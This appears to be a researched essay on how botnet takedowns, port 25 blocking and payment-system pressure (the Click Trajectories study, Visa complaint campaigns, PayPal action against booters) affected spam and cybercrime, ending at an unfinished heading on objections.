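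Grum had much weaker defences. Its bots contained the addresses of a few control servers and had no fallback. In July 2012 FireEye and Spamhaus persuaded companies in the Netherlands and Panama to disconnect some of these servers. The operators quickly set up replacements in Ukraine, and the researchers had those disconnected too. No court was involved. Grum's collapse suggests that voluntary disconnection can have a lasting effect when the defenders pursue the replacements and the bots have no other way to find a control server.

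Necurs had the opposite design, with a very large supply of fallback domain names. Microsoft worked out more than six million domains that the bots would try over the following 25 months and reported them to registries around the world, so the registries could block them before the botnet's operators registered them. This meant Microsoft did not have to buy them. But most of Necurs had already been quiet for about a year, so its failure to return is weaker evidence than Rustock's that the takedown worked.

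Emotet is the hardest case to explain by technical measures alone. It began as a tool for stealing bank details and became a service that sent malicious email and sold access to the computers it infected. In January 2021 police in several countries took over its servers, Ukrainian police arrested two people, and the authorities later sent the infected computers a program that uninstalled the malware. In November 2021 Emotet reappeared on computers infected with another botnet, TrickBot. The old machines were no longer usable, but people who had the Emotet program and a partner willing to distribute it could build a new network.

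In *Analyzing and Modeling Longitudinal Security Data*, Edwards, Hofmeyr and colleagues used spam records to estimate the effects of past takedowns. According to the summary of their findings in *Marked for Disruption* (2021), most takedowns had little effect after six weeks, and those that included a seizure did best over the long term. Seizures need a court's support and months of preparation, so some of their advantage may come from the rest of the operation.

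According to The Register (2013), *Beheading Hydras*, a study of 45 active botnets, found that those with a second communication channel were far more resilient. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) studied services that flood websites with traffic for a fee, and found that there, too, attacks fell for at most about six weeks after the first wave of takedowns. That wave came around Christmas, when attacks often decline, so the true effect may have been smaller.

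The cases suggest that whether operators can recover their old bots depends on fallback channels, and that cleaning infected computers limits how many bots are left to recover. Arrests affect whether the operators will build another network. Emotet's developers were still free and had a profitable business to return to. Rustock's operators were also free, but they had lost their botnet during a slump in pharmacy spam and there was a reward for their capture, which may be why no second Rustock appeared.

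### Operation Endgame

European and American police have since tried to wear operators down with repeated takedowns. Operation Endgame, which began in May 2024, targets malware that gives criminals their first access to a computer. Criminals often use that access to install ransomware, which locks the victim's files until the victim pays. Some of this malware spreads through spam, but police no longer measure success by the volume of email.

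The table gives the results of its main phases. The 2024 figures come from Fortune (2024). The May 2025 figures come from Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025) and Help Net Security's *DanaBot botnet disrupted, QakBot leader indicted*. The November 2025 figures come from TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs*. The 2026 figures come from Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) and Otto's *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (2026).

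| Phase | Some of the malware targeted | Servers | Domains | Suspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Bumblebee, IcedID, SmokeLoader, TrickBot | Over 100 | Over 2,000 | 4 arrests |
| May 2025 | Bumblebee, DanaBot, Qakbot, TrickBot | About 300 | 650 | 20 arrest warrants |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | Over 1,000 | 20 | 1 arrest |
| June 2026 | SocGholish, StealC, Amadey | 326 | 142 | – |
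| November 2026 | CastleRAT, Gootloader, StealC | 235 | 257 | – |

Several names appear twice because the malware came back. Bumblebee vanished after the first phase and resurfaced later in 2024, as SecurityWeek's *Bumblebee Malware Loader Resurfaces Following Law Enforcement Takedown* reported, so the police targeted it again in May 2025. DanaBot returned six months after its takedown. ThaiCERT's *DanaBot Resurfaces After Six-Month Hiatus Despite Major Takedown Operation* (2025) describes new control servers that used Tor, a network that hides a server's location, which makes the server harder for marshals to find and seize.

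The police have adapted too. In the first phase they removed the malware from more than ten thousand infected computers, according to Spamhaus. They also used a seized database to identify and detain customers of SmokeLoader. This addressed a weakness of earlier takedowns, after which customers who lost one botnet rented another. After the June 2026 action against StealC, a program that steals passwords, the Dutch police kept watching for new servers. Politie's *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026) reports that the authorities had taken down 102 of them by 12 November, 80 through the Dutch police.

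That 102 servers had to be taken down in under five months shows how readily StealC's users replaced the ones they lost. But each replacement was also at risk from the day it went online. Endgame's totals count what the police seized, which is a poor measure of how much crime they prevented. The head of the Shadowserver Foundation, which took part, said that the 2024 action had "made a dent", though some of the malware had returned.

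Authorities can now disrupt even botnets that have no central servers. On 31 August 2026 US authorities and Europol disrupted Sality, whose bots communicate directly with one another, by redirecting their traffic to servers that investigators controlled. The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) reports that Sality gave its operator access to as many as a million machines at its peak.

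### Blocking direct mail from home connections

Internet access providers can limit spam from infected computers without finding the control servers. Mail servers receive messages from one another on port 25, a numbered channel reserved for that purpose. Home users rarely need it, because their mail program uses a different port to log in to a server at their provider or a company such as Google, and that server delivers the message.

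Many bots skip this step and deliver spam straight to each recipient's mail server. A bot looks up the MX record of the recipient's domain, a public entry that lists the server receiving the domain's mail, and connects to that server on port 25. When Microsoft's researchers infected a clean computer with Rustock, it looked up mail servers 2,238 times within 24 minutes. If the access provider blocks outgoing connections on port 25, the bot can still receive commands and look up mail servers, but it can't deliver spam directly to servers outside the provider's network.

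This chokepoint is unusual because it involves thousands of access providers. It works because the spammer doesn't choose among them. An infected computer uses whatever connection its owner pays for, and the operator can get around the block only by infecting computers elsewhere or sending the mail another way. The harm to lawful users is small, since providers can exempt the few customers who run their own mail servers.

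The block works best where many providers adopt it together. Brazil's internet steering committee coordinated the country's access providers, which introduced the block on home connections around the end of 2012. Brazil was an obvious place to try it because it had 12% of the world's bots in early 2011, second only to India, according to Commtouch.

Rustock's operators could already get around such a block. Their control servers gave some bots usernames and passwords for Hotmail, Microsoft's email service, which the bots used to send spam over an encrypted connection. This traffic looks much like a customer using webmail to an access provider, but Microsoft could see how many messages each account sent and suspend the account.

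## The 2010 study that traced spam purchases to three banks

The McColo and Rustock takedowns stopped botnets from sending spam. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko and colleagues instead studied what a spammer needs after somebody clicks on a link. They collected nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010, worked out which affiliate programs the links led to, and bought goods from the shops. They found that three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the spam that advertised medicines, replica luxury goods and pirated software.

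### From a spam link to a bank

Anti-spam companies and other partners supplied seven streams of spam links, and the researchers added links from captured spam bots that they ran in a closed network. These sources produced 969 million links. Most were repeats, and links to the same domain nearly always led to the same affiliate program, so the researchers' software visited only enough links to cover the domains behind 98% of the total. It followed any redirects and saved the page a customer would see. Other software recorded which registrar had sold each domain and which machines served it.

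The researchers then grouped pages with similar code and kept the groups that mentioned brands such as Viagra, Rolex or Microsoft. This left 69,002 domains, which accounted for 38% of the links. Identifying the affiliate program behind each shop was harder, because one program may offer its spammers many designs. Stefan Savage, one of the study's leaders, learned to recognise most programs on sight, and a student turned what he noticed into rules that software could apply. Savage looked at tens of thousands of pages, according to ;login:'s *Interview with Stefan Savage* (2011). The researchers identified 45 programs, of which 30 sold medicines, 10 sold replicas and 5 sold software.

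Anyone can look up a shop's registrar and web server, but only the record of a card payment identifies its acquiring bank, so the researchers had to buy things. Getting the university's permission took at least a year. Most prepaid gift cards were useless because their statements left out the number that identifies the merchant's bank. Statements for a local supermarket's card included it, but new American reporting rules then led the card's issuer to stop allowing foreign purchases. Chris Kanich, who had led the Storm study, telephoned card issuers until he found one that would create a new Visa card for each purchase and provide the full payment record.

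The researchers also had to pass for ordinary customers. They ordered from internet addresses near the delivery address and answered the shops' confirmation calls on prepaid phones. To stay within the law, they bought only medicines that needed no prescription and software they already had a licence for. They attempted 120 purchases. Payment was authorised for 76 and the money moved for 56, and all but seven of those 56 orders arrived. They paid no program more than $277.

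The researchers visited the link in the Viagra email from the Grum botnet and found the registrar and the servers. They recognized the shop from the page's design as Pharmacy Express, a brand of a Russian affiliate program called Mailien, and used the payment record to identify the bank in Baku as Azerigazbank. Because Mailien's other shops used the same payment arrangements, they could link all of Mailien's spam, 23% of the total, to Azerigazbank.

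Some programs denied any connection with spam and said that spammers had stolen their shop designs. The researchers tested this by also buying from the official sites of two of the largest, GlavMed and RX-Promotion. The bank, order numbers and confirmation emails matched those of the shops advertised in spam, which makes the denials hard to believe.

### What the 95% measures

The 76 authorised purchases led to only 13 banks. The table shows the three largest. Each percentage is the sum of the spam shares of the programs that the study links to that bank.

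| Bank | Country | Main programs | Approximate share of spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azerigazbank | Azerbaijan | RX-Promotion, Mailien, GlavMed | 63% |
| St. Kitts-Nevis-Anguilla National Bank | St Kitts and Nevis | ZedCash (herbal products and replicas) | 18% |
| DnB Nord | Latvia | EvaPharmacy, Online Pharmacy | 15% |

The study based these figures on how much spam advertised each program, but several accounts misdescribed them. *Study Sees Way to Win Spam Fight* (Markoff, 2011), a New York Times report, gave the 95% as a share of the researchers' card transactions, and RFE/RL gave it as a share of the whole industry's transactions. The project's own web page, by Levchenko and colleagues, describes Azerigazbank's 60% as a share of the researchers' purchases.

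*Show Me the Money*, by Kanich, Weaver and colleagues, found that a program's share of spam can differ greatly from its share of sales. Many programs numbered their orders consecutively, so the researchers could make two test purchases some days apart and see how many orders had come in between. Around the start of 2011, seven pharmacy programs together received more than 82,000 orders a month, and three software programs more than 37,000. These counts include orders whose payment failed and orders from customers who had arrived through search engines.

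Software made up about 2% of the spam in *Click Trajectories*, but 31% of the orders at these ten programs. None of the three largest banks handled software, so they could have processed at most 69% of the ten programs' orders. Including ZedCash, whose order numbers were too complicated to use, would raise that figure. The payments were still highly concentrated, but probably less so than the 95% figure suggests.

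In *Spam as a Business*, Schneier (2011) recommended going after the banks, and Savage and Kanich answered readers' objections below the post. One reader thought that 100 purchases were too few to be statistically meaningful. Kanich replied that the researchers had chosen the purchases to reach as many programs as possible, rather than sampling at random. This is a good answer if each program uses only one bank. Repeat purchases supported that assumption, with two exceptions.

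The study linked some brands to a bank only indirectly. Dr. Maxman, a herbal brand of ZedCash, accounted for 11% of the spam, but the study's list of banks and their customers does not include it. The researchers apparently assigned it to the bank in St Kitts because other ZedCash brands used that bank. If Dr. Maxman used a different one, the three banks' share drops to about 84%.

The study also left out a good deal of spam. The researchers did not examine gambling or pornography, for institutional reasons, although Savage thought both probably produced more spam than software did. All the purchases used Visa. Some spam does not involve card payments, such as messages that promote a company's shares so that the sender can sell at a higher price, and Savage accepted that action on banks would not affect it.

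### Registrars, hosting companies and banks compared

For each kind of supplier, Levchenko and colleagues calculated how much spam would stop working, at least temporarily, if the largest supplier cut off the spammers, if the two largest did, and so on. They counted a domain's spam as blocked only if every machine that served the domain went offline. The table also shows their findings on replacements.

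| | Registrars | Web hosting | Acquiring banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest supplier | NauNet (Russia), almost 40% of advertised domains | Evolva Telecom (Romania), over 10% of web servers | Azerigazbank, over 60% of spam |
| Alternatives | About 900 | Thousands of companies, millions of infected computers | Few banks accept such merchants |
| Price of a replacement | Under $1 in bulk | From about $30 a month | Set-up fees, plus any holdback lost at the old bank |
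| Time to replace | Minutes | Little or none | Five days to several weeks |

Registrars and hosting companies were less promising targets than their concentration suggests. Over 80% of the spam led to sites on 100 internet addresses, but the remaining sites used another 2,336, often for the same affiliate programs, so the programs could host their sites elsewhere. A spammer could also hide a server behind infected computers that passed on its traffic. Access to these computers cost $5 to $10 per thousand in Asia and about $200 per thousand in Western countries.

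A merchant account takes longer to replace because the bank, the card network and usually a payment processor all have to approve the merchant, which takes days or weeks. Some middlemen let merchants use the middlemen's own existing accounts, but the researchers found none who would provide one in less than five days.

The suppliers were a less promising target. The researchers received parcels from 13 of them. Nearly all the pills came from India and all the replicas from China. The researchers saw no clear bottleneck and thought suppliers were probably plentiful.

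### What happened when registrars acted

*On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (Liu, Levchenko and colleagues, 2011) measured two interventions by the domain industry, which show that a concentrated supply helps little when replacements are cheap.

China's internet registry, CNNIC, controls names ending in .cn. For much of 2007 and 2008 it offered them for one yuan, or less than 15 cents, and spammers bought them in large numbers. On 14 December 2009 it began requiring buyers to submit paper documents, and restricted purchases by individuals and purchases through foreign registrars. The lowest price rose to about 69 yuan, or $10.

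Spammers stopped registering .cn names almost at once. Much of the drop in registrations came before the announcement, so some spammers may have known about it in advance. The spammers' stock of unused .cn names lasted about six weeks. Then, within a week in late January 2010, they switched to .ru, Russia's domain. Their .ru registrations rose to the level that .cn had reached before, and the total volume of spam did not change.

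The other intervention involved eNom, an American registrar that sold over 8% of the world's domains. Critics had accused it for years of ignoring illegal pharmacies. CircleID's *When Registrars Look the Other Way, Drug Dealers Get Paid* (2010) describes a letter in which the association of American pharmacy boards told eNom that sites using its domains displayed fake pharmacy licences. On 21 September 2010 eNom agreed to let LegitScript, a company that checks online pharmacies, identify the offenders. eNom then began suspending their domains, which made the sites unreachable and stopped the owners from moving the names to another registrar.

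Liu and colleagues had a list of 14,286 .com domains that spam had advertised for pharmacies between 20 September and 31 October. eNom had sold 1,223 of these and had suspended 825 (67%) of those by late January. The owners of another 151 moved them to other registrars before eNom suspended them. A hundred of the 151 belonged to RX-Promotion, which transferred them to a single registrar over three days in October, probably to protect them.

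The agreement therefore had a real effect at eNom itself, but the suspended domains made up only about 6% of the pharmacy domains on the list. Most were suspended on 22 December, more than seven weeks after the last date any of the domains could have entered the list. An earlier study of the Storm botnet had found that spammers advertised a domain for less than six days on average, so by December many of the suspended domains had probably already made their owners the money they expected. KnujOn's *Rogue Domain Registrars* (2012) still listed eNom among twelve registrars it accused of serving illegal drug sellers.

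Liu and colleagues thought that raising the minimum price of domains everywhere would hurt spammers more than a local increase. If RX-Promotion had bought the same number of domains, a tenfold price rise would have taken its spending on them from 1.5% to 15% of revenue, enough to use up most or all of a typical program's profit. In practice, programs would have used each domain for longer, and every honest domain owner would have paid the higher price too.

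### Whether the programs could change banks

Levchenko and colleagues kept buying from the major programs for four months after the main study. Many programs still used the same bank. Others had switched, usually in January or February 2011, but nearly always to a bank already among the 13. EvaPharmacy, for example, moved from DnB Nord to a Russian bank that had previously handled software sales. The only addition was Bank Standard, another bank in Azerbaijan.

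The researchers took this as evidence that few banks were available to spammers. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because RX-Promotion, GlavMed and Mailien, which together had accounted for 59% of the spam in the study, all moved to Bank Standard on or around 25 January. Unless their shares had changed a great deal, Bank Standard was now handling payments for more than half of the spam, though it had not appeared in the autumn.

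The follow-up also showed that some programs already had accounts at more than one bank. When a card payment to a program called DrugRevenue failed for lack of funds, the program promptly tried again through two other banks. A program with spare accounts can lose one and keep selling, though it may still forfeit the money the bank has held back. The estimate of days or weeks applies to a program that has to open a new account.

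The follow-up also did not test what would happen under sustained pressure, since the study did not appear until May. By then its list of banks was out of date. McCoy and colleagues report that DnB Nord had closed nearly all of its accounts for such merchants in mid-February, and according to Krebs on Security, the programs at Azerigazbank had left before publication. Any measure that relied on a list of banks would have to keep the list current.

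### The proposal to refuse payments

Levchenko and colleagues expected that getting an acquiring bank to drop a spammer would take longer than it would take the spammer to open an account at another bank. Patents and trademarks differ between countries, so the sales might not be illegal where the bank was. Spammers often said that they were meeting a real need in the West and that Western companies only wanted to protect their markets, and some people in several of the countries concerned sympathised with this view. Savage said that the acquiring banks "don't care", according to iTnews' *Visa threatens banks over spammer accounts*.

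The researchers therefore proposed acting on the customer's side of the transaction. Every card payment carries a merchant category code, which describes the type of shop, and a number that identifies the shop's bank, known as the acquiring bank. American card issuers would refuse an online payment if the shop's code was one that spammers used, such as the code for pharmacies, and its bank was on a list of banks known to serve spammers. Test purchases would keep the list current.

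Suppose an American had ordered pills from Pharmacy Express in October 2010. Azerigazbank would have asked the customer's bank for the money, and the customer's bank would have refused because the request carried a pharmacy code and came from a listed bank. Mailien would then have needed another bank, which defenders could have added to the list after a single test purchase. Savage told Markoff that defenders could identify the banks far faster than spammers could find new ones, "and for basically zero cost".

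The proposal needs the cooperation of American card issuers. According to Krebs on Security, seven banks had issued the cards used for more than half of all sales over four years at the world's largest illegal online pharmacy. If only those seven refused the payments, spammers could make up for the lost sales by sending more spam, much as they can when a filter blocks half of it. Sending more would stop helping only if nearly all issuers took part.

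It was not clear that issuers would want to do this, because they earn fees when customers use their cards. Savage wrote on Schneier's blog that he could not say whether they had the right incentives. Visa declined to comment to Markoff.

Several of Schneier's readers doubted that the plan would work even if the issuers agreed. They expected another shady bank to take over as long as spam made enough money, or spammers to start banks of their own. One pointed out that spam had always come back after the loss of a botnet or a hosting company. Savage answered that a banking relationship was much more expensive to replace than either. He said the aim was to reduce spam to an acceptable level at a reasonable cost, since nobody could stop it altogether. The reader overlooked that difference in cost, but he was right that nobody could know how well spammers would adapt until somebody tried the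 plan.

A more specific weakness was the reliance on category codes. Most shops in the study used the right code. All the software purchases were coded as computer software stores and 85% of the pharmacy purchases as drug stores, probably because Visa heavily fined banks that disguised risky merchants. But ZedCash used a vague code for direct marketing, and Greenline, the only pharmacy program with an American bank, presented itself as an electronics shop. If issuers began to refuse payments by code, every program would have a reason to miscode its sales. Programs could also hide their banks by turning away test buyers. McCoy and colleagues later saw pharmacy programs use both tactics.

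The researchers pointed to a precedent in the United States, where card issuers already refused certain payments for online gambling. *Operation Choke Point* (Murray, 2014) argues that the gambling case showed the danger of such measures. When regulators pressured the companies that processed gambling payments, banks became wary of those companies, and some gambling businesses turned to less scrupulous processors or disguised their transactions.

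The plan could also harm honest merchants. An honest pharmacy that banked with Azerigazbank would have lost its American online customers along with the spammers. Using the category code would have limited the damage, because hotels and bookshops that used the bank could still have taken American cards. Levchenko and colleagues acknowledged that the legal case was stronger for prescription medicines, counterfeits and pirated software than for herbal products, which the law barely regulated. ZedCash's herbal brands alone accounted for about 13% of the spam.

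Others have objected to using the payment system against legal businesses. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Turning Credit Cards into Comprehensive Financial Surveillance* (2025) argues that American officials informally pressured banks to act against the firearms industry, and that gun-control groups later persuaded several states to require a separate category code for gun shops. The spam proposal was narrower because it applied only to certain banks. But an issuer that can refuse pharmacy payments to a list of banks can do the same to any other trade, so the protection for lawful businesses depends on who decides what goes on the list.

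One of Schneier's readers asked why Visa and Mastercard could not shut the spammers out of their networks. Savage replied that the card networks could not enforce American law in other countries, whereas American issuers operated where the sales were illegal. In the end the networks acted rather than the issuers, using their own contracts with the acquiring banks.

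## What happened when merchant accounts were closed, 2011–2012

In June 2011, a month after *Click Trajectories* appeared, Visa tightened its rules for banks that served online pharmacies and other risky merchants. In November, companies whose medicines and software the spam shops copied began reporting large numbers of the shops' merchant accounts. In *Priceless*, McCoy and colleagues followed 40 affiliate programs before and during this campaign. The campaign nearly halted card sales of pirated software, but most pharmacies moved to other banks and carried on at a higher cost.

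### The parties to a card payment

When a customer pays by card, the shop's acquiring bank sends a request through the card network to the issuing bank, which approves or refuses it. This approval, called authorization, only reserves the money, which moves at settlement, usually about a day later. A test buyer can identify the acquiring bank from the authorization, even if the shop never completes the sale.

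Merchants often deal with a bank through a middleman. Many banks use outside sales companies to recruit merchants, and some payment companies process many merchants' sales through their own arrangement with a bank. McCoy and colleagues suspected that several large pharmacy programs shared a middleman, because the programs left Azerigazbank together and then moved together again later in 2011, to the International Bank of Azerbaijan.

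A customer can dispute a payment many months after a sale, and if the merchant has disappeared by then, the acquiring bank must pay. Many banks therefore refuse pharmacies and other high-risk merchants, and those that accept them charge much more. An ordinary shop might pay under 2% of each sale, but a payment company that serves high-risk merchants may charge 10% or more, plus up to $2 per transaction. These merchants also commonly have 10% of their revenue held back for 90 to 180 days.

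On GlavMed and SpamIt's 2009 sales, banks would have held back between $1.7 million and $3.3 million at any time. Losing the whole holdback would cost a typical program between six weeks' and six months' profit.

### Visa's rules and the complaint route

From 2007, Visa's rules required every transaction to be legal in both the customer's country and the merchant's, according to *Testimony of Denise Yee, Visa Inc*, a statement to the US Senate in February 2011. A spam shop's bank therefore could not defend a sale just because it was legal in the bank's own country.

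Visa adopted this rule after a dispute over AllofMP3.com, a Russian music site. Its bank cut it off in 2006 after record companies complained, and the site's owner sued. A Russian court found that the bank had broken its contract and ordered it and Visa to resume service. Visa then let the bank process the site's payments within Russia. The case showed that a card network's contracts cannot override the law of the country where a merchant operates.

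Visa relied on brand owners to find illegal sales, because payment records do not show whether a pill is genuine and customers who knowingly buy cheap copies do not complain. Under the procedure Yee described, a brand owner reported a website and Visa made a test purchase to identify the acquiring bank. The bank had five business days to investigate and reply. Unless it could show that the sales were lawful, it had to close the account or make the merchant stop selling the goods. If the sales were clearly illegal and the bank did nothing, Visa could act against the bank. Few brand owners used the procedure, and Visa had received only 30 inquiries in six months.

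Complaints soon became easier to make. Payment companies, brand owners and the White House had been negotiating a simpler process since 2010. In September 2011 the International AntiCounterfeiting Coalition, a trade group in Washington, announced a website where its members could report shops. The coalition and its contractors would identify the shops' merchant accounts and handle the complaints. Some brand owners also made their own test purchases.

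The June 2011 rules gave banks more reason to respond. Visa put pharmacies in its high-risk category, alongside gambling and some direct marketing. To sign up new online merchants in that category, a bank needed $100 million in equity capital and a good record in Visa's risk programs. The rules listed the unlawful sale of prescription drugs and the sale of counterfeit goods as examples of illegal transactions. They also set higher fines, which rose with each violation, and a bank that kept breaking the rules could lose the right to open merchant accounts.

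Krebs on Security (2012) quotes a pharmacy program's manager, who described the results on a Russian forum. Little changed for several months, but in November 2011 Visa began imposing fines of $25,000 for every domain that used brand names such as Viagra or Cialis, far more than the domain itself cost. The manager wrote that every sizeable program had since paid hundreds of thousands of dollars, that some banks had stopped serving pharmacies, and that others approved almost none of their payments.

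### What programs did after losing an account

McCoy and colleagues attempted 676 orders over about two years, and 429 succeeded. Of the 40 programs, 25 sold medicines and 15 sold pirated software. The payments went to 30 banks, though most of the pharmacy purchases went through 12. The researchers also obtained details of about 170 complaints against the accounts of more than 25 programs.

In nearly every case, an account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. PharmCash, a pharmacy program, kept its accounts a little longer. In mid-November 2011 it had one at the State Bank of Mauritius and another at TBC Bank in Georgia. After complaints about both, it stopped using them within two months and opened a new account at each bank. After more complaints, it moved to two banks in China.

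The table shows what happened after accounts went out of use, meaning that no later test purchase went through them. The researchers knew of complaints about 48 of these accounts and of none about the other 185. For each account, they checked which bank handled the next successful purchase from the same program.

| Next successful purchase | Pharmacies, no complaint | Pharmacies, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
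|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the same bank | 49 (35%) | 3 (9%) | 18 (41%) | 2 (13%) |
| At a different bank | 66 (47%) | 25 (78%) | 18 (41%) | 8 (50%) |
| None | 26 (18%) | 4 (13%) | 8 (18%) | 6 (38%) |
| Total accounts | 141 | 32 | 44 | 16 |

Complaints made it much harder for a program to stay at its bank. The program's next payment went through the same bank in 36% of cases with no known complaint, but in only 10% of cases after a complaint. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

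It is less clear how often complaints stopped a program from selling altogether. Among software sellers, the share with no further successful purchase rose from 18% to 38% after complaints. Among pharmacies it fell from 18% to 13%, because most moved to a different bank. But the later figures rest on only six software accounts and four pharmacy accounts. If complaints had no effect, a rise as large as the one for software would still occur about one time in nine.

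The last row of outcomes is also hard to interpret. A failed purchase might mean that a program had lost its bank, or that it had recognised a test buyer. Most of the complaints came late in the study, which left less time for another successful purchase. The researchers knew of only some complaints, so a few of the 185 accounts may be in the wrong group.

Spare accounts helped some programs. In 13 of the 33 cases where a program changed banks after a complaint, its next payment went through an account the researchers had seen before. Mailien used only one account at a time, which cost less, but it could not process the researchers' orders while switching.

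### Why the software campaign succeeded

The evidence from inside the software trade is stronger than the evidence from the six accounts in the table. In November 2011 a large software company, which the researchers had agreed not to name, began a campaign against every program that sold pirated software and pursued each new merchant account the programs opened. Stefan Savage told Krebs on Security that the company had acted very quickly, "and not only for their own products".

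The researchers had found 13 affiliate programs that sold software, using only four banks. After the campaign began, payments spread across 11 new banks, and three of the original four disappeared from the records. One of those three, Latvijas Krajbanka, had run into a banking crisis at about the same time, so the complaints do not explain every move. But in late November a program called OEMPay told its affiliates that its bank had stopped working and that it would close while it looked for another. A forum member declared that the business was in decline and a week later wrote that all the software programs had closed, although at least two had survived.

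Pursuing every new account made the programs unattractive even to companies that specialised in risky merchants. Such companies accept the risk because they expect to earn high fees for some time, but a complaint that is likely to arrive within weeks leaves them little time to do so. Covering every program also mattered, because a program that kept its bank could have taken its rivals' affiliates. Savage wrote in a comment on the Krebs article that the top 10% of affiliates brought in 75–85% of a program's revenue, and that affiliates left when payments became unreliable.

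Brand owners had not pursued the pharmacies as thoroughly, and the pharmacy trade was larger, more sophisticated and more profitable. Still, Savage wrote in October 2012 that two pharmacy programs, CashAdmin and RxCashCow, had basically shut down, and that the rates banks charged pharmacies for new accounts had roughly doubled. Those rates had been about 10% of revenue, so doubling them would cut a typical program's profit by at least half, unless the program paid its affiliates less.

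None of this shows how much spam the campaign prevented, because McCoy and colleagues counted accounts, not emails. Spam volume stayed low throughout 2012, but it had already fallen before the complaints began. It is also hard to say what caused a decline in fake antivirus software, which frightens people into paying to remove infections they do not have. eWeek's *Fake Antivirus Declines After June Raids Shut Down Credit Card Payments* reports that police in several countries had raided one gang and seized five bank accounts. A day later, Russian authorities arrested the head of ChronoPay, a company that had processed card payments for many of the sellers.

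### How the sellers adapted

Programs tried to turn test buyers away before sending the card details to the bank. Fourteen pharmacy programs telephoned customers to check their orders. Some programs refused cards from particular issuing banks, so the researchers had to obtain cards from several. One program, 4RX, stopped offering Visa to visitors from the United States but still offered it to those from Europe. Others asked for a photo of the customer's driving licence and card, and one began asking for a prescription.

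These checks also drove away real customers. After RxPayouts (another name for RxCashCow) began requiring photo identification in January 2012, one affiliate reported that only about 10% of orders went through. Some programs accepted orders only from existing customers, though repeat orders had made up about 30% of sales at the programs whose records had leaked. These restrictions cost spammers far more than rewording an email to get past a filter.

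Sellers also exploited the rule that only the owner of a brand could complain about it. Two software sellers, OmegabidSoft and CD OEM, stopped selling the complaining company's products but kept selling copies of other companies' software, and their banks continued to serve them. In 2012 several pharmacies replaced brand names with the names of the active ingredients, such as sildenafil citrate for Viagra. This weakened the trademark complaint, but many American customers may not have known what sildenafil citrate was, and the card networks might also have been able to act on patent grounds.

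Sellers made their accounts harder to recognise by mislabeling transactions. Most pharmacies had used the correct category code in 2010, but after Visa singled out the pharmacy codes, sellers began to present themselves as grocers or cosmetics shops. Almost 50% of pharmacy payments in the last eight months of the study carried the wrong code, and nearly 70% in the last two. If card issuers had refused payments with pharmacy codes, as had been proposed earlier, they would by then have missed most of these transactions.

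Some sellers ran their payments through another business's account. One software program used the account of a car rental agency in Spain, and two pharmacy programs used an online wallet company. These arrangements broke the card networks' rules whatever the shop sold, so many banks closed such accounts as soon as they found out, without waiting for a complaint from a brand owner.

Programs that lost card payments altogether tried bank transfers, Western Union, cash on delivery, PayPal and Bitcoin, with little success. Savage wrote that sales fell by about 90%, because most American customers would not use an unfamiliar method to buy something they could get elsewhere.

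Acting against merchant accounts therefore still required detection. Somebody had to find each account, as a filter has to find each spam message, and the sellers were trying to hide. But there were far fewer accounts than messages. McCoy and colleagues saw 233 accounts go out of use in about two years, while Rustock at its peak sent over 250,000 emails a second. A test purchase cost a few tens of dollars, and the buyer had to obtain fresh cards, addresses and phone numbers. A program that had to leave its bank could lose more than $1 million in holdbacks.

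### PayPal, Bitcoin and attacks for hire

Later research applied the same approach to "booters", which flood websites with traffic for a fee. Most took payment through PayPal. For *Stress Testing the Booters* (2015), researchers monitored the payment accounts of 23 booters for about six weeks in 2014, then began reporting them to PayPal. PayPal investigated the accounts, froze the money in them and looked for others.

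The average life of an account fell from just over a week to about three and a half days. PayPal payments were unavailable 20% of the time before the reports began and 63% of the time afterwards. Seven of the 23 services closed. Most of the others added different payment methods, but many also kept opening PayPal accounts even after losing money in old ones, which suggests that Bitcoin did not work as well for them.

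The researchers had to keep monitoring the booters to find their replacement accounts. One service used 22 new accounts after the reports began. Some services hid where their customers came from by sending them to PayPal through an intermediate website. Others had customers ask a person for payment details, which an automated search could not easily do.

Leaked records from vDOS, one of the largest booters, provide better evidence of what happened to revenue. Brunt, Pandey and McCoy analysed two years of these records in *Booted*, a period in which vDOS earned more than $597,000 and launched 915,000 attacks. According to a summary of their results in Krebs on Security (2017), vDOS's PayPal income had averaged $28,523 a month over five months and had fallen by $12,458 by August 2015, while its Bitcoin income rose by $6,360, offsetting about half of the loss.

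vDOS then tried other companies that accepted cards. They brought in $18,167 in September 2015 but only $1,700 the following June, probably because they found out what vDOS was selling and closed its accounts. By July 2016 vDOS accepted only Bitcoin. Its monthly revenue had fallen from a peak of over $42,000 to just over $20,000, and its attacks from almost 100,000 a month to just under 60,000. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, in *Undermining Cybercrime*, found that customers who had used regulated payment methods were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin.

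One reader of the Krebs article called this interpretation nonsense, claiming that PayPal had been closing booter accounts for years and that less than half of the money in them ever reached vDOS's owners. According to the reader, $20,000 in Bitcoin was therefore worth more to them than $40,000 mostly in PayPal. If half of the PayPal money had reached the owners, their income before August 2015 would have been about $23,000 a month, not far from what they later earned in Bitcoin. Their income may therefore have fallen less than their revenue. But the reader offered no evidence, and vDOS still launched 40% fewer attacks. A bigger weakness is that the study covers one service with incomplete attack records, so other causes may have contributed.

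Cryptocurrency kept booters in business. *Assessing the Aftermath* reports that PayPal closed more booter accounts in 2017, which greatly reduced the services' revenue and led them to switch to cryptocurrency. Police were still taking down booters years later. A seller who accepts Bitcoin directly needs no acquiring bank, so no bank can close the account or keep a holdback. Customers still have to obtain the currency, and some booters linked to websites that sold it for card payments.

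How well cryptocurrency substitutes for card payments depends on how much trouble the customer will take. Card networks had handled 96% of GlavMed's revenue, and most of its customers could easily go without pills from a spam email. Savage expected alternative payments to work better with frightened ransomware victims and determined buyers of drugs such as oxycodone. According to *Cut the Purse Strings* (Horsley, 2018), sellers of illegal wildlife had still found little use for cryptocurrency by 2018. Many in China preferred e-wallets such as WeChat Pay, which were then harder for outsiders to monitor than card payments.

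### Objections to cutting off payments

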